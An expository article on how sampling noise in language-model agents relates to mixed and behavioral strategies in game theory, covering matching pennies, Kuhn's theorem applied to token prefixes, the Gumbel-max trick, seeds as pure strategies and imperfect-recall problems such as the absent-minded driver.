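# Sampling noise and deliberate randomization in language-model agents

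## Two kinds of randomness in an agent's choice

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution it has just computed. A language-model agent is a program that turns this text into actions, such as quoting a price, placing a bid or picking a file to inspect. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same agent may act differently in identical situations, and this variation is called *sampling noise*.

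Game theory has a separate use for randomness. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gives the examples of random audits, which deter tax evasion, and random sales, which keep rivals and shoppers from anticipating prices. Both are cases of *deliberate randomization*, in which someone chooses target probabilities for the available actions and then acts so that the actions follow them. An onlooker who saw only a few actions might not be able to tell this from sampling noise, but an opponent who saw many might profit from the difference, and a game with two coins shows why.

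### Matching pennies

Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal their choices at the same time. Even keeps both pennies if they match, and Odd keeps both if they differ. The table gives each player's gain in pennies.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | Even +1, Odd −1 | Even −1, Odd +1 |
| Even shows tails | Even −1, Odd +1 | Even +1, Odd −1 |

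A *pure strategy* is a complete plan that fixes one action for every situation a player may face. This game has only one situation, so each player has two pure strategies, heads and tails. A *best response* is the strategy that pays most against a given strategy of the other player. If Even shows heads, Odd's best response is tails. Even's best response to tails is tails, Odd's best response to that is heads, and Even's best response to heads is heads, which restarts the cycle. In every cell of the table, one of the two players would therefore gain by switching. A player who always shows the same side loses a penny a round to an opponent who learns which side it is.

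A player can avoid being exploited by using a *mixed strategy*, a random draw among pure strategies. (Games with several moves also allow a separate draw at each decision point, called a behavioral strategy; with a single move, the two are the same.) Suppose Odd shows heads with probability q. Even then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 pennies from showing heads and 1 − 2q from showing tails. Even does best by always showing heads if q is above one half and always showing tails if it is below. Even has nothing to exploit only when q is exactly one half. By the same arithmetic, Odd has nothing to exploit only when Even also shows heads with probability one half.

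Two fair coin tosses therefore form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one such equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. His proof uses a rule that takes any set of mixed strategies and shifts probability toward the pure strategies that would give a player a higher payoff than the current mixture. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged. No player can then get a higher payoff by switching strategies, so that set is an equilibrium.

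The exact probabilities matter. If Even shows heads 60 percent of the time, Odd can show tails in every round and earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 pennies a round on average, without predicting any individual toss.

### The opponent's payoffs fix the mixture

Ordinary matching pennies is so symmetric that it hides where the one half comes from. Foster uses a lopsided version from a 2001 study by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, who ran it with human subjects. The player called Row wants to match and the player called Column wants to mismatch, but one of Row's prizes is adjustable. In units of a base prize, the payoffs are:

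| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row k, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 1, Column 2 | Row 2, Column 1 |

Raising k from 2 to 8 quadruples Row's prize for matching on Top. In equilibrium, Row still does not play Top more often, although most people at first think Row should.

Let Row play Top with probability p. Column expects p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right, which are equal only when p is one half. This value doesn't depend on k because none of Column's prizes do. Now let Column play Left with probability q. Row expects kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/k. A bigger prize for Row therefore changes Column's behavior but not Row's. The probability that Column plays Left falls from one half at k = 2 to one quarter at k = 4 and one eighth at k = 8. Because Column plays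 Left less often as Row's prize there grows, Row's expected earnings rise only from 1.5 base prizes at k = 2 to 1.875 at k = 8.

Bonanno (2015), a game theory textbook, gives the general result behind this. If an equilibrium mixture puts positive probability on two pure strategies, both must give the player the same expected payoff against the others' strategies. Otherwise the player would do better by moving all the probability to the one with the higher payoff. Bonanno points out that a player at equilibrium therefore has no incentive to use its own mixture, since any single action in it would do just as well. Randomizing serves only to keep the other player indifferent.

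### From scores to an action

A language model has no separate organ for choosing. At each step it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*. The sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next position.

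Suppose the agent must answer with one of two letters, and the logit of the first is higher by 2. The sampler picks the first letter 98 percent of the time at temperature 0.5, 88 percent at temperature 1, and 73 percent at temperature 2. At temperature 0, by convention, it always takes the top-scoring token. The odds between the two letters are exp(gap / T), where the gap is the difference in logits and T is the temperature. For Column to play Left with probability one eighth at temperature 1, the logit of Right must exceed that of Left by ln 7, about 1.95. For a fair coin, the two logits must be equal.

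A user could reach the intended probabilities by adjusting the temperature only by luck or by knowing the gap in advance. Raising the temperature moves a two-way choice toward one half and lowering it moves the choice toward certainty, but no setting changes which token is more likely. If the model favors the wrong action, that action's probability stays above one half at every positive temperature. One temperature also normally applies to many prompts, whose gaps will differ. Foster found that, as expected, higher temperatures moved the choices of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) toward one half, which is the equilibrium for Row but not for Column once k is above 2.

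Raising the temperature can fail to produce even a 50-50 split when a model strongly favors one outcome. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked several models, all of them now old, to flip a fair coin. Llama 3 answered heads every time at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1, and 97 percent of the time at 1.5. GPT-4 answered heads 89 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 80 percent at 1.5. Higher temperatures were impractical because the output began to fill with random text, and the researchers could no longer extract a coin flip from it. They argue that an unbiased draw requires the model to put the right probability on each outcome and the sampling procedure to preserve those probabilities.

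The second requirement is easy to overlook because it depends on more settings than temperature. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This helps keep a stray token from spoiling a paragraph, but it can also remove a rare action altogether. In 2025 Anthropic lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99, according to its *Release Notes*. If an agent should audit one tax return in 200, its model might give "skip" a probability of 0.995 and "audit" 0.005. The old default keeps both actions, but the agent never audits under the new one because "skip" alone exceeds the threshold.

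Users of many commercial models have little control over sampling settings. AWS's *Request and Response*, which documents Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service, gives temperature a default of 1 and a maximum of 1, so a user can sharpen the distribution but not flatten it. OpenRouter, which routes requests to models from many companies, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as no longer supported for Claude Opus 4.7. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message in which gpt-5-nano rejects any temperature except the default of 1. A table compiled by users in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, indicates that OpenAI's reasoning models generally take no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none". Forum posts are weak evidence about policy, but Foster too could set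 the temperature only where a provider's interface allowed it, and adds that the providers do not disclose all of their sampler settings.

### When the reasoning settles the choice

So far the action has been a single token. Most current agents write out some reasoning first, often hundreds of tokens of it, and only then give an answer. Each of those tokens is also a random draw, and the answer depends on all of them. The probability of an action becomes an average over everything the model might have written on the way:

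P(action) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(action | r)

where r stands for one complete stretch of reasoning. If the reasoning ends by recommending Top, the chance that the answer is Top will usually be close to one. The final draw then contributes almost nothing. What randomness remains lies in *which* argument the model happened to write, and if nearly all of its arguments lead to Top, the agent will play Top nearly always, at a temperature that looks generous.

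In the lopsided game, Foster read 68 replies drawn at random from the rounds where k was 4 or 8. Sixteen came from Gemma 4, an open-weight model, and in all of them the model computed the equilibrium mixture correctly and then argued for one action. In one reply, it said that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

The argument for picking any one action is hard to fault if the opponent's behavior stays fixed, because every action in an equilibrium mixture has the same expected payoff. But if the agent breaks the tie the same way each time, an opponent who notices can exploit the pattern. A model that reasons about a single decision in isolation has no information that would reveal this risk.

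### Selection and implementation

Bonanno describes the traditional reading of a mixed strategy, in which the player uses a random device to choose. A bidder who wants to offer $100 with probability one third and $200 with probability two thirds can roll a die, offering $100 on a 1 or a 2 and $200 on anything else. Deliberate randomization has two steps, which Foster tests separately. *Selection* is choosing the right probabilities, here one third and two thirds. *Implementation* is producing actions that follow them, here by rolling the die and abiding by the result. Foster's game with an opponent requires both steps. A companion task has no opponent and states the probabilities, so it requires only implementation.

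An agent can get one step right and the other wrong. The Gemma 4 replies got the mixture right but never drew from it. An agent with an excellent random number generator can draw accurately from the wrong mixture, for instance by playing Top nine times in ten because Top has the big prize.

Implementation also requires draws that are unpredictable given everything the opponent has seen so far, in addition to the right long-run frequencies. A player who alternates heads and tails shows each exactly half the time but loses every round to an opponent who has noticed the pattern. GPT-4 at temperature 0 often produced this alternating sequence when Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked it for 20 coin flips in a row.

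If an agent makes each decision in a fresh conversation with the same prompt and settings, its sampled choices are independent, and an opponent who lacks the seed (the starting value of the random number generator) cannot predict the next one with certainty. But an equilibrium mixture depends on the opponent's payoffs, whereas the model's logits come from training and shift with the wording of the prompt. Something would have to make the sampling probabilities match the equilibrium ones.

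If nothing does, the noise is of limited use. If the earlier agent, whose logits differ by 2, plays ordinary matching pennies as Even and favors heads, it shows heads in 88 percent of rounds at temperature 1. Odd can't predict any one round with certainty but still earns about 0.76 pennies a round on average by always showing tails. The question is whether sampling noise can ever produce the equilibrium mixture or only scatters an agent's choices around a pattern that an opponent can learn.

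## Kuhn's theorem applied to token sampling

A player with a mixed strategy makes one random draw before the game starts, whereas a language model makes a fresh draw for every token. In 1953, the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved that, for a player who forgets nothing, a series of separate draws can produce exactly the same play as one draw among complete plans. Sampling token by token can therefore supply the randomness that a mixed strategy requires, if the model meets that condition.

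### Information sets and perfect recall

Kuhn drew a game as a tree in which each branch is a move and each path from the root ends in an outcome. A player often has to move without knowing everything that has happened. An *information set* is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. In matching pennies, Odd's two positions (Even has chosen heads, Even has chosen tails) form one information set because Even's penny is still hidden. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2022) describes Kuhn's pure strategy as a rule that assigns a move to each of a player's positions, with the same move throughout an information set. No path may pass through the same information set twice.

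A player with several information sets can draw one complete plan at random before play (a mixed strategy) or draw an action separately at each information set (a behavioral strategy).

A behavioral strategy takes far fewer numbers to specify than a mixed strategy. In an exercise in Bonanno, a player has four information sets, with two choices at one of them and three at each of the others. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 complete plans, so a mixed strategy takes 53 probabilities (the last one follows because they sum to one). A behavioral strategy takes 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. It is surprising that seven probabilities can replace 53, because a mixed strategy can correlate the player's choices at different information sets.

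Kuhn's theorem states that if a player has *perfect recall*, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioral strategy. Perfect recall means that at every move the player remembers everything it knew at its earlier moves and every choice it made there. Two strategies are equivalent if they give every outcome the same probability, whatever strategies the other players use. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks leave out: if every mixed strategy has a behavioral equivalent, the player must have perfect recall. Heymann and his co-authors proved both directions for games with continuous actions, such as naming any price on a scale.

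Converting a behavioral strategy into a mixed one is easier than the reverse. The player makes all its draws in advance, one for each information set, and records the results as a plan.

### The conversion rule

Suppose a player first chooses L or R. After R it has nothing more to do, and after L it chooses l or r. Its mixed strategy puts probability 0.3 on the plan Ll, 0.2 on Lr and 0.5 on R. (A fully complete plan would also fix what a player who intends R would do after L, but this never affects play, so the example merges those plans.)

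Kuhn's theorem rests on a rule for turning these weights into probabilities at each decision point:

P(action at a point) = (weight of plans that reach the point and choose the action) / (weight of plans that reach the point)

A plan "reaches" a point if it makes all of the player's own choices on the way there. All three plans reach the first choice, and two of them choose L, so L gets probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Only Ll and Lr reach the second choice, so l gets 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and r gets 0.4. A player who draws each choice separately with these probabilities plays L and then l with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is the original weight on Ll.

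The proof repeats this multiplication along a longer path. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the player's own choices on the way to some outcome, and let W(a₁, …, aⱼ) be the total weight of the plans that make the first j of them. With the mixed strategy, the player makes all n choices with probability W(a₁, …, aₙ). With the converted strategy, the probability is

W(a₁) × W(a₁, a₂) / W(a₁) × … × W(a₁, …, aₙ) / W(a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

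Each denominator cancels the numerator before it, which leaves W(a₁, …, aₙ) again. The probabilities of the opponents' moves and of chance moves multiply both results by the same factor, so every outcome keeps its probability.

Perfect recall ensures that the rule gives one answer for each information set. A player who remembers its own choices has made the same ones at every position in the set, so the same plans reach all of those positions. If the player has forgotten a choice, different plans may reach different positions in the same set, and the rule may then give different ratios for those positions.

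Bonanno works an example in which an opponent moves in between. Player 1 chooses a or b, then Player 2 chooses c or d with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Player 1 moves again, choosing e or f, only after b and d. Player 1's mixed strategy gives the plans ae, af, be and bf the weights 1/12, 4/12, 2/12 and 5/12. The rule gives b probability 7/12 and then e probability 2/7. The probability of e is calculated only from the plans that contain b, because a player who has chosen a never gets to use the e in its plan. Adding up all the plans that contain e would wrongly give 3/12. The conversion doesn't use Player 2's probabilities. The path b, d, e then has probability 7/12 × 2/3 × 2/7 = 1/9, the same as under the mixed strategy.

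Game solvers sometimes work with the W values directly. *Game of Thought* (2026), which applies game theory to how language models seek information, calls this representation the *sequence form*. It is about as compact as the behavioral form but easier to optimize, because behavioral probabilities multiply along a path and payoffs are therefore not linear in them.

### Token prefixes as decision points

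A language model's decision points are its *prefixes*. A prefix is all the text in the model's context when it picks the next token, including the prompt, anything an opponent or a tool has added, and the tokens the model has already produced. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) likewise treats models that generate one symbol at a time as policies whose states are prefixes and whose actions are symbols.

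In Kuhn's terms, each prefix at which the model must choose is an information set. If two positions differ only in something the model has not read, such as whether Odd's penny shows heads or tails, they share a prefix and the model must use the same probabilities in both. Token sampling is a behavioral strategy because the softmax supplies probabilities at each prefix and the sampler makes a separate draw from them. The prefix also contains every earlier token, so the agent has perfect recall as long as nothing drops out of its context.

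For an agent that reasons first, the earlier average over stretches of reasoning becomes a sum over all the token paths that end in the action. The probability of each path is the product of its token probabilities:

P(action) = Σ_y Πᵢ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where y runs over the complete token sequences that end in that action. Suppose an agent playing Row in the lopsided game writes a single word of reasoning before it answers:

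| Reasoning | Probability | Top after it | Contribution to Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| "mix" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.78 |

The agent plays Top 78 percent of the time, although no single token in the table has that probability. Another agent might write "prize" with probability 0.78 and "mix" otherwise, then always play Top after "prize" and Bottom after "mix". Its action is fixed once it has written either word, but an opponent who sees only the actions could not tell the two agents apart.

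Researchers describe the randomness in such agents at whichever level suits them. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) restricts actions to one token, so the token distribution is the agent's policy and there are no probabilities to sum. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) treats a whole response as a single draw from the distribution over messages that the token probabilities induce.

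The theory of language models has a version of Kuhn's conversion. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines the probability of the next symbol after a prefix as the probability that a text begins with the prefix followed by that symbol, divided by the probability that it begins with the prefix. If the plans Ll, Lr and R were three texts with the same weights, this formula would again give L probability 0.5 and then l probability 0.6. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) states the general theorem that for every probability distribution over finite strings, some model produces it one symbol at a time.

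In both settings, the ratio is undefined at any point with probability zero. A game theorist can assign any probabilities there because play never reaches that point. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) adopts the convention that the text ends immediately.

A list of a language model's complete plans would be far too long to write down. Even with a vocabulary of two tokens and texts of ten tokens, there are 1,023 prefixes at which the model must choose a token, so there are 2¹⁰²³ complete plans, a number with 308 digits. A behavioral strategy needs only 1,023 probabilities, and the model computes each one only when it reaches that prefix. The matching mixed strategy is also too long to write down, but a computer can easily sample from it.

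### All the noise in advance

The tool for this is the *Gumbel-max trick*, which Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, describe as a way to sample from a set of options using only their unnormalized log-probabilities. A model's logits are exactly that. For each token i, the sampler draws a number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and turns it into *Gumbel noise*:

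gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

The Gumbel-max trick adds independent standard Gumbel noise gᵢ to each token's logit zᵢ (divided by the temperature, if that is not 1) and takes the token with the largest sum. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) credits the trick to Gumbel in 1954 and to Maddison and colleagues in 2014.

An analogy with alarm clocks shows why this reproduces the softmax. Each token has a clock that rings after a time of −ln uᵢ / exp(zᵢ). The numerator is an exponentially distributed random time with an average of one, and dividing it by exp(zᵢ) speeds up the clocks of tokens with high logits. The token with the largest zᵢ + gᵢ is the one whose clock rings first. The chance that a token's clock rings first equals its rate, exp(zᵢ), divided by the sum of all the rates. This is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), the softmax at temperature 1.

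The earlier agent chooses between two letters with logits of 2 and 0. If the uniform draws are 0.5 and 0.9, the noise is about 0.37 and 2.25. Adding it to the logits gives 2.37 and 2.25, so the agent chooses the first letter. If the first draw is 0.2 instead, its noise is about −0.48, the totals are 1.52 and 2.25, and the agent chooses the second letter. Over many draws, the agent chooses the first letter 88 percent of the time, as before.

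If the computer draws the noise for every position in the text before the model writes anything, nothing random remains during writing. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (Kim, Doucet and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a deterministic map from a sequence of noise to a sequence of tokens, and if the noise is random, the texts follow the model's own distribution. The noise and the logits together determine one token for every prefix the model might have reached, including those that don't occur in the text it ends up writing. The model with its noise fixed is therefore a pure strategy, and drawing the noise at random before play makes it a mixed strategy.

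The unused parts of such a plan have a practical application. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) examines how a model's text would have continued if an earlier token had been different. In the paper's example, a model answers that its favorite color is blue and adds that it is the color of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and samples the rest with new noise, the answer may instead go on to thank the user for asking. Reusing the original noise preserves the answer's structure, and purple is described as the color of lavender. In game-theoretic terms, reusing the noise shows what the plan prescribed at a point that play had not reached.

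### Seeds as pure strategies

A computer normally takes its noise from a pseudo-random generator, whose seed fixes every later value. Once the model, prompt and sampling settings are fixed, each seed corresponds to a pure strategy, and picking a seed at random is the single draw of a mixed strategy. The match is very slightly inexact because, with 2⁶⁴ equally likely seeds, every probability is a multiple of 2⁻⁶⁴. Chatzi and colleagues store the generator's state at each step, which takes a few integers per token, instead of a noise value for every word in the vocabulary. They could not keep only the original seed, because restarting the generator from it on a longer input would pair the noise with the wrong positions.

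Sampling settings change which plans the seeds produce. At temperature 0, every seed gives the same plan. Chatzi and colleagues implement top-k and top-p by choosing the token with the largest sum from only those that pass the filter, so no seed can lead to an action that the filter has removed.

An opponent who knows the probabilities faces a mixed strategy unless they also know the seed, in which case they face a pure strategy and can work out every action in advance. The agent also needs a fresh seed each time it plays. If it opens a new conversation for each round with the same prompt and seed, and the computation repeats exactly, it will make the same choice every time, even if it assigns heads and tails equal probability.

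Many different sets of plans can produce the same token probabilities. Suppose the first token is L or R and the second is l or r, each with probability one half. One program could toss a single coin for the second token, with heads meaning l after either first token. A second could toss a separate coin for each prefix. A third could toss a single coin, with heads meaning l after L but r after R. All three programs produce each of the four texts a quarter of the time. But if the text was Ll, the token that would have followed R is certainly l in the first program, l or r with equal chances in the second, and certainly r in the third.

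Chatzi and colleagues had to choose among such mechanisms because they were asking about texts that the model never wrote. They chose Gumbel noise partly because it tends to keep the original token unless the change has made another token relatively more likely. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) instead uses a single uniform random number for each position. The choice of mechanism does not matter in a game, because payoffs depend only on what the players actually do. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, by Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020), contains an analogue of the programmer with a coin for each prefix. They proved that under perfect recall, any mixed strategy is equivalent to one that randomizes independently at each decision point.

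Sometimes only the text was recorded, without the noise used to sample it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives an algorithm for sampling noise values that could have produced the observed text. This amounts to discarding every plan that does not lead to the observed point, as the denominator of Kuhn's rule does.

Some newer models make all their random draws before generating any text. Kim and colleagues train a second model on pairs of noise and text from an ordinary model, so that it can turn noise into a whole text in as little as one step. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) describes a model that draws a random input for each position and maps them all to a text in one call. Kuhn's equivalence is exact for the ordinary model and its own noise map. A model trained to copy that map only approximates it, so its action probabilities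 may differ from the ordinary model's.

### Existence and the right probabilities

Within one context, the timing of the draws cannot distinguish deliberate randomization from sampling noise. A player who chooses a mixture randomizes deliberately whether they roll a die once before the game or again at each move. If nobody chose a model's probabilities, its output is equally noisy whether a single seed fixes the whole text or the model draws token by token. Deliberate randomization requires selecting the right probabilities, which Kuhn's theorem does not address. The theorem applies equally to a good mixture and to an agent that shows heads 88 percent of the time in matching pennies.

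The theorem guarantees that suitable token probabilities exist for any target. For example, when the adjustable prize k is 8, Column should play Left with probability one eighth. An agent could reason without favoring either action, then give the token "Left" probability one eighth. Alternatively, its reasoning could always settle the answer, as long as the possible reasoning texts that argue for Left have a total probability of one eighth.

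In the second arrangement, the probabilities of early tokens must account for how the sequence could continue. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that computing exact token-by-token probabilities from a distribution over whole sequences requires summing over every possible continuation. A language model instead uses a network to estimate the result, and its basic training fits these estimates to a body of text by maximum likelihood. That training would make one eighth of the model's arguments end in Left only if the training text had the same proportion.

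Small errors can also build up over a long text. If each token on a 20-token route has probability 0.99, the whole route has probability of about 0.82. If each has 0.98, the route's probability falls to about 0.67. The agent's action probabilities may change less than this, because many of the other routes may end in the same action.

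## When an agent forgets between decisions

Kuhn's theorem applies to a language-model agent only while all its earlier text stays in its context. An agent has *imperfect recall* if it can reach the same prefix after making different choices or observations. Randomizing once before play and randomizing again at each decision can then give different results, and which works better depends on what the agent has forgotten.

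### How agents lose their past

The simplest case is a program that calls the model separately for each decision without passing on any history. Unless something else in the prompt differs, the model cannot tell its second call from its first. Long conversations lose text more gradually. Anthropic's *Context windows* mentions chat interfaces with a rolling window, which drops the oldest text as new text arrives. Other software replaces older turns with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

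An agent can also lose its reasoning while the visible conversation remains. For example, an agent might decide in its reasoning to take the northern road tomorrow, but reply only that it is ready to leave. If that reasoning is gone the next day, the agent has to choose again, with a new draw.

Anthropic has changed how its API handles Claude's reasoning from earlier turns. *Context windows*, which dates from the time of Claude 4.6, states that the API removes this reasoning unless it belongs to a tool call still in progress. Under the newer rules in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* help article, developers send encrypted blocks of reasoning back with each exchange so that Claude has the full conversation. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the server decrypts the original reasoning for the model, while developers see at most a summary. A random draw that appears only in the reasoning can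 therefore carry over from turn to turn, even though the developer cannot read the original text.

An agent's earlier reasoning does not always carry over. On several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, developers with new accounts get an error if they edit an earlier message, unless they have chosen to let the API drop the reasoning that came after the edit. The API also drops reasoning that the current model cannot read, which can happen when a conversation moves to a different model. For long conversations, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide recommends starting the next request with only a summary and the new instruction, so that no earlier reasoning remains and the model "thinks afresh".

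Several copies of a model can also work for the same person or company. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues note that it can be useful to treat such copies as one agent, although no copy has all the information the others have. Game theorists do the same with human teams. For example, *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes a team facing an adversary as a single player with imperfect recall.

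Some designers want their agents to forget. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the example of a driving assistant that steps in after a serious error. It has to judge the driver's skill but is not allowed to store information about the driver. *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes that language models examine private information in separate contexts and commit to forgetting it afterwards, with secure hardware to make the commitment credible. An inventor could then show an idea to a buyer's agent without giving it away if the sale fell through.

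### Two legs and one guarded road

Suppose a courier agent must travel two legs and choose the north or south road on each. An adversary guards one of the roads throughout, and the agent succeeds only if it takes the other road on both legs. A program calls the model separately for each leg. The second call specifies that this is the second leg, but not which road the agent took on the first.

If the courier could toss a fair coin once and use the result on both legs, it would succeed half the time, whichever road the adversary guards. No strategy guarantees more, because the probabilities of going north twice and going south twice add up to at most one, and the adversary can guard whichever road the courier is more likely to take twice.

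The courier might instead draw separately on each leg, going north with probability p on the first and q on the second. It then succeeds with probability pq if the adversary guards the south road and (1 − p)(1 − q) if the adversary guards the north road. The product of these two probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16 because x(1 − x) never exceeds 1/4. They therefore can't both exceed 1/4, so an adversary who knows p and q can hold the courier's success rate to 1/4 or less. Flipping a fair coin on each leg achieves exactly 1/4. With three legs, a single draw kept for the whole trip still succeeds half the time, but separate draws succeed at most 1/8 of the time against such an adversary.

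Kuhn's conversion rule fails at the second leg. The plan "north, north" reaches only the position after a northern first leg, and "south, south" reaches only the position after a southern one. The rule therefore gives north a probability of 1 at one position and 0 at the other, but the courier cannot tell the positions apart and must use the same probability at both. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) calls this kind of forgetting *A-loss recall*, in which the player remembers everything up to its own action and then forgets the action.

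The game also has no Nash equilibrium if the courier must draw separately. The courier can succeed at least half the time against any mixture the adversary uses by always taking the less guarded road, but the adversary can hold the courier to a quarter against any pair of separate draws. In an equilibrium, the courier's success rate would therefore have to be both at least a half and at most a quarter, which is impossible. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) note that games of imperfect recall are not, in general, guaranteed to have an equilibrium in behavioral strategies.

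With ordinary sampling, two calls make two separate draws. The program could instead use the same seed for both legs and change it for each journey, but the agent will reliably choose the same road twice only if the two prompts are identical. If they differ at all, even just in the leg number, the sampler adds the same noise to slightly different logits, and the answers may not match. A mismatch is more likely if the agent reasons before it answers.

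### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a problem in which keeping one draw is the worse choice. A driver must take the second exit from a highway to get home, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and driving past both exits leads to a motel, with a payoff of 1. The driver cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

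This is *absent-mindedness*, in which a player can reach the same information set twice in one play. Kuhn's definition of a game ruled it out, but Piccione and Rubinstein allow it. The courier has forgotten which road it took but knows it has already made one choice, while the driver doesn't know even that. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) draws the same distinction and uses "forgetful" only for cases like the courier's.

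The driver has two pure strategies. Always exiting gives a payoff of 0, and always continuing gives a payoff of 1. With a mixed strategy, he tosses a coin at the bar to choose one of these plans and follows it at both exits, so his expected payoff is between 0 and 1. He never gets home, because getting home takes a different action at each exit.

If he instead makes a fresh draw at each exit and continues with probability p, his expected payoff is

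4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

His average payoff is highest when he continues with probability p = 2/3, so he should exit with probability 1/3 each time. He then takes the first exit in three cases out of nine, gets home in two and reaches the motel in four, for an average payoff of 4/3.

When a language-model agent receives the same prompt at each exit, the sampler makes these fresh draws automatically. At temperature 1, the agent earns 4/3 if the logit of "continue" exceeds that of "exit" by ln 2, about 0.69. If the program sets the temperature to 0 or uses the same seed for both calls, the agent takes the same action twice and earns at most 1.

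Noise can help even when the probabilities aren't exactly right. The formula gives more than 1 for every p between one third and one. An agent whose logit for continuing is 2 higher than its logit for exiting continues 88 percent of the time and earns about 1.20, even if nobody chose that probability. If the logit for exiting is 2 higher instead, the agent earns only about 0.43.

| | One draw kept for both decisions | Fresh draw at each decision |
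|---|---|---|
| Courier's chance of success | 1/2 | at most 1/4 |
| Driver's expected payoff | at most 1 | up to 4/3 |

The driver benefits from randomness although he has no opponent. Piccione and Rubinstein prove a result they credit to Isbell (1957): a lone decision maker who is not absent-minded always has a pure strategy at least as good as any behavioral strategy. Such a player visits each information set at most once, so the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities there, and the player loses nothing by always choosing the best action. The driver may visit his only information set twice, so his expected payoff includes a p² term. The courier needs randomness only because of the adversary, and could go north every time if nobody guarded the roads.

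Copies of an agent with the same instructions can be in the driver's position. Tewolde, Oesterheld and their co-authors describe a system that recommends content on many phones, which cannot communicate during the day. If every phone followed the same pure strategy, all users would see the same content and the operator would learn very little. The phones can avoid this by each making a separate random draw, as long as they don't share a seed.

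### The dispute over the driver's reasoning

The driver's best plan at the bar is clearly to exit with probability one third. The dispute is about what he should think when he reaches an exit and reconsiders.

The conflict is easiest to see if he can't randomize. His best plan is to continue at both exits, for a payoff of 1. When he arrives at an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now would give him 0 at the first or 4 at the second, an average of 2, so he wants to abandon his plan. Yet he knew at the bar that he would reach an exit, and he has learned nothing since.

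Allowing him to randomize doesn't remove the conflict. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first. In the long run, 60 percent of his arrivals are at the first exit, so he might assign that exit a probability of 0.6. Suppose he can choose a new p that will apply now and at any later exit. His expected payoff is

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, so he would now rather exit with probability 2/3. Changing the plan also changes how often he reaches the second exit, and therefore his beliefs about which exit he is at. The only plan he would never want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. Evaluated from the bar, that plan is worth only about 1.19.

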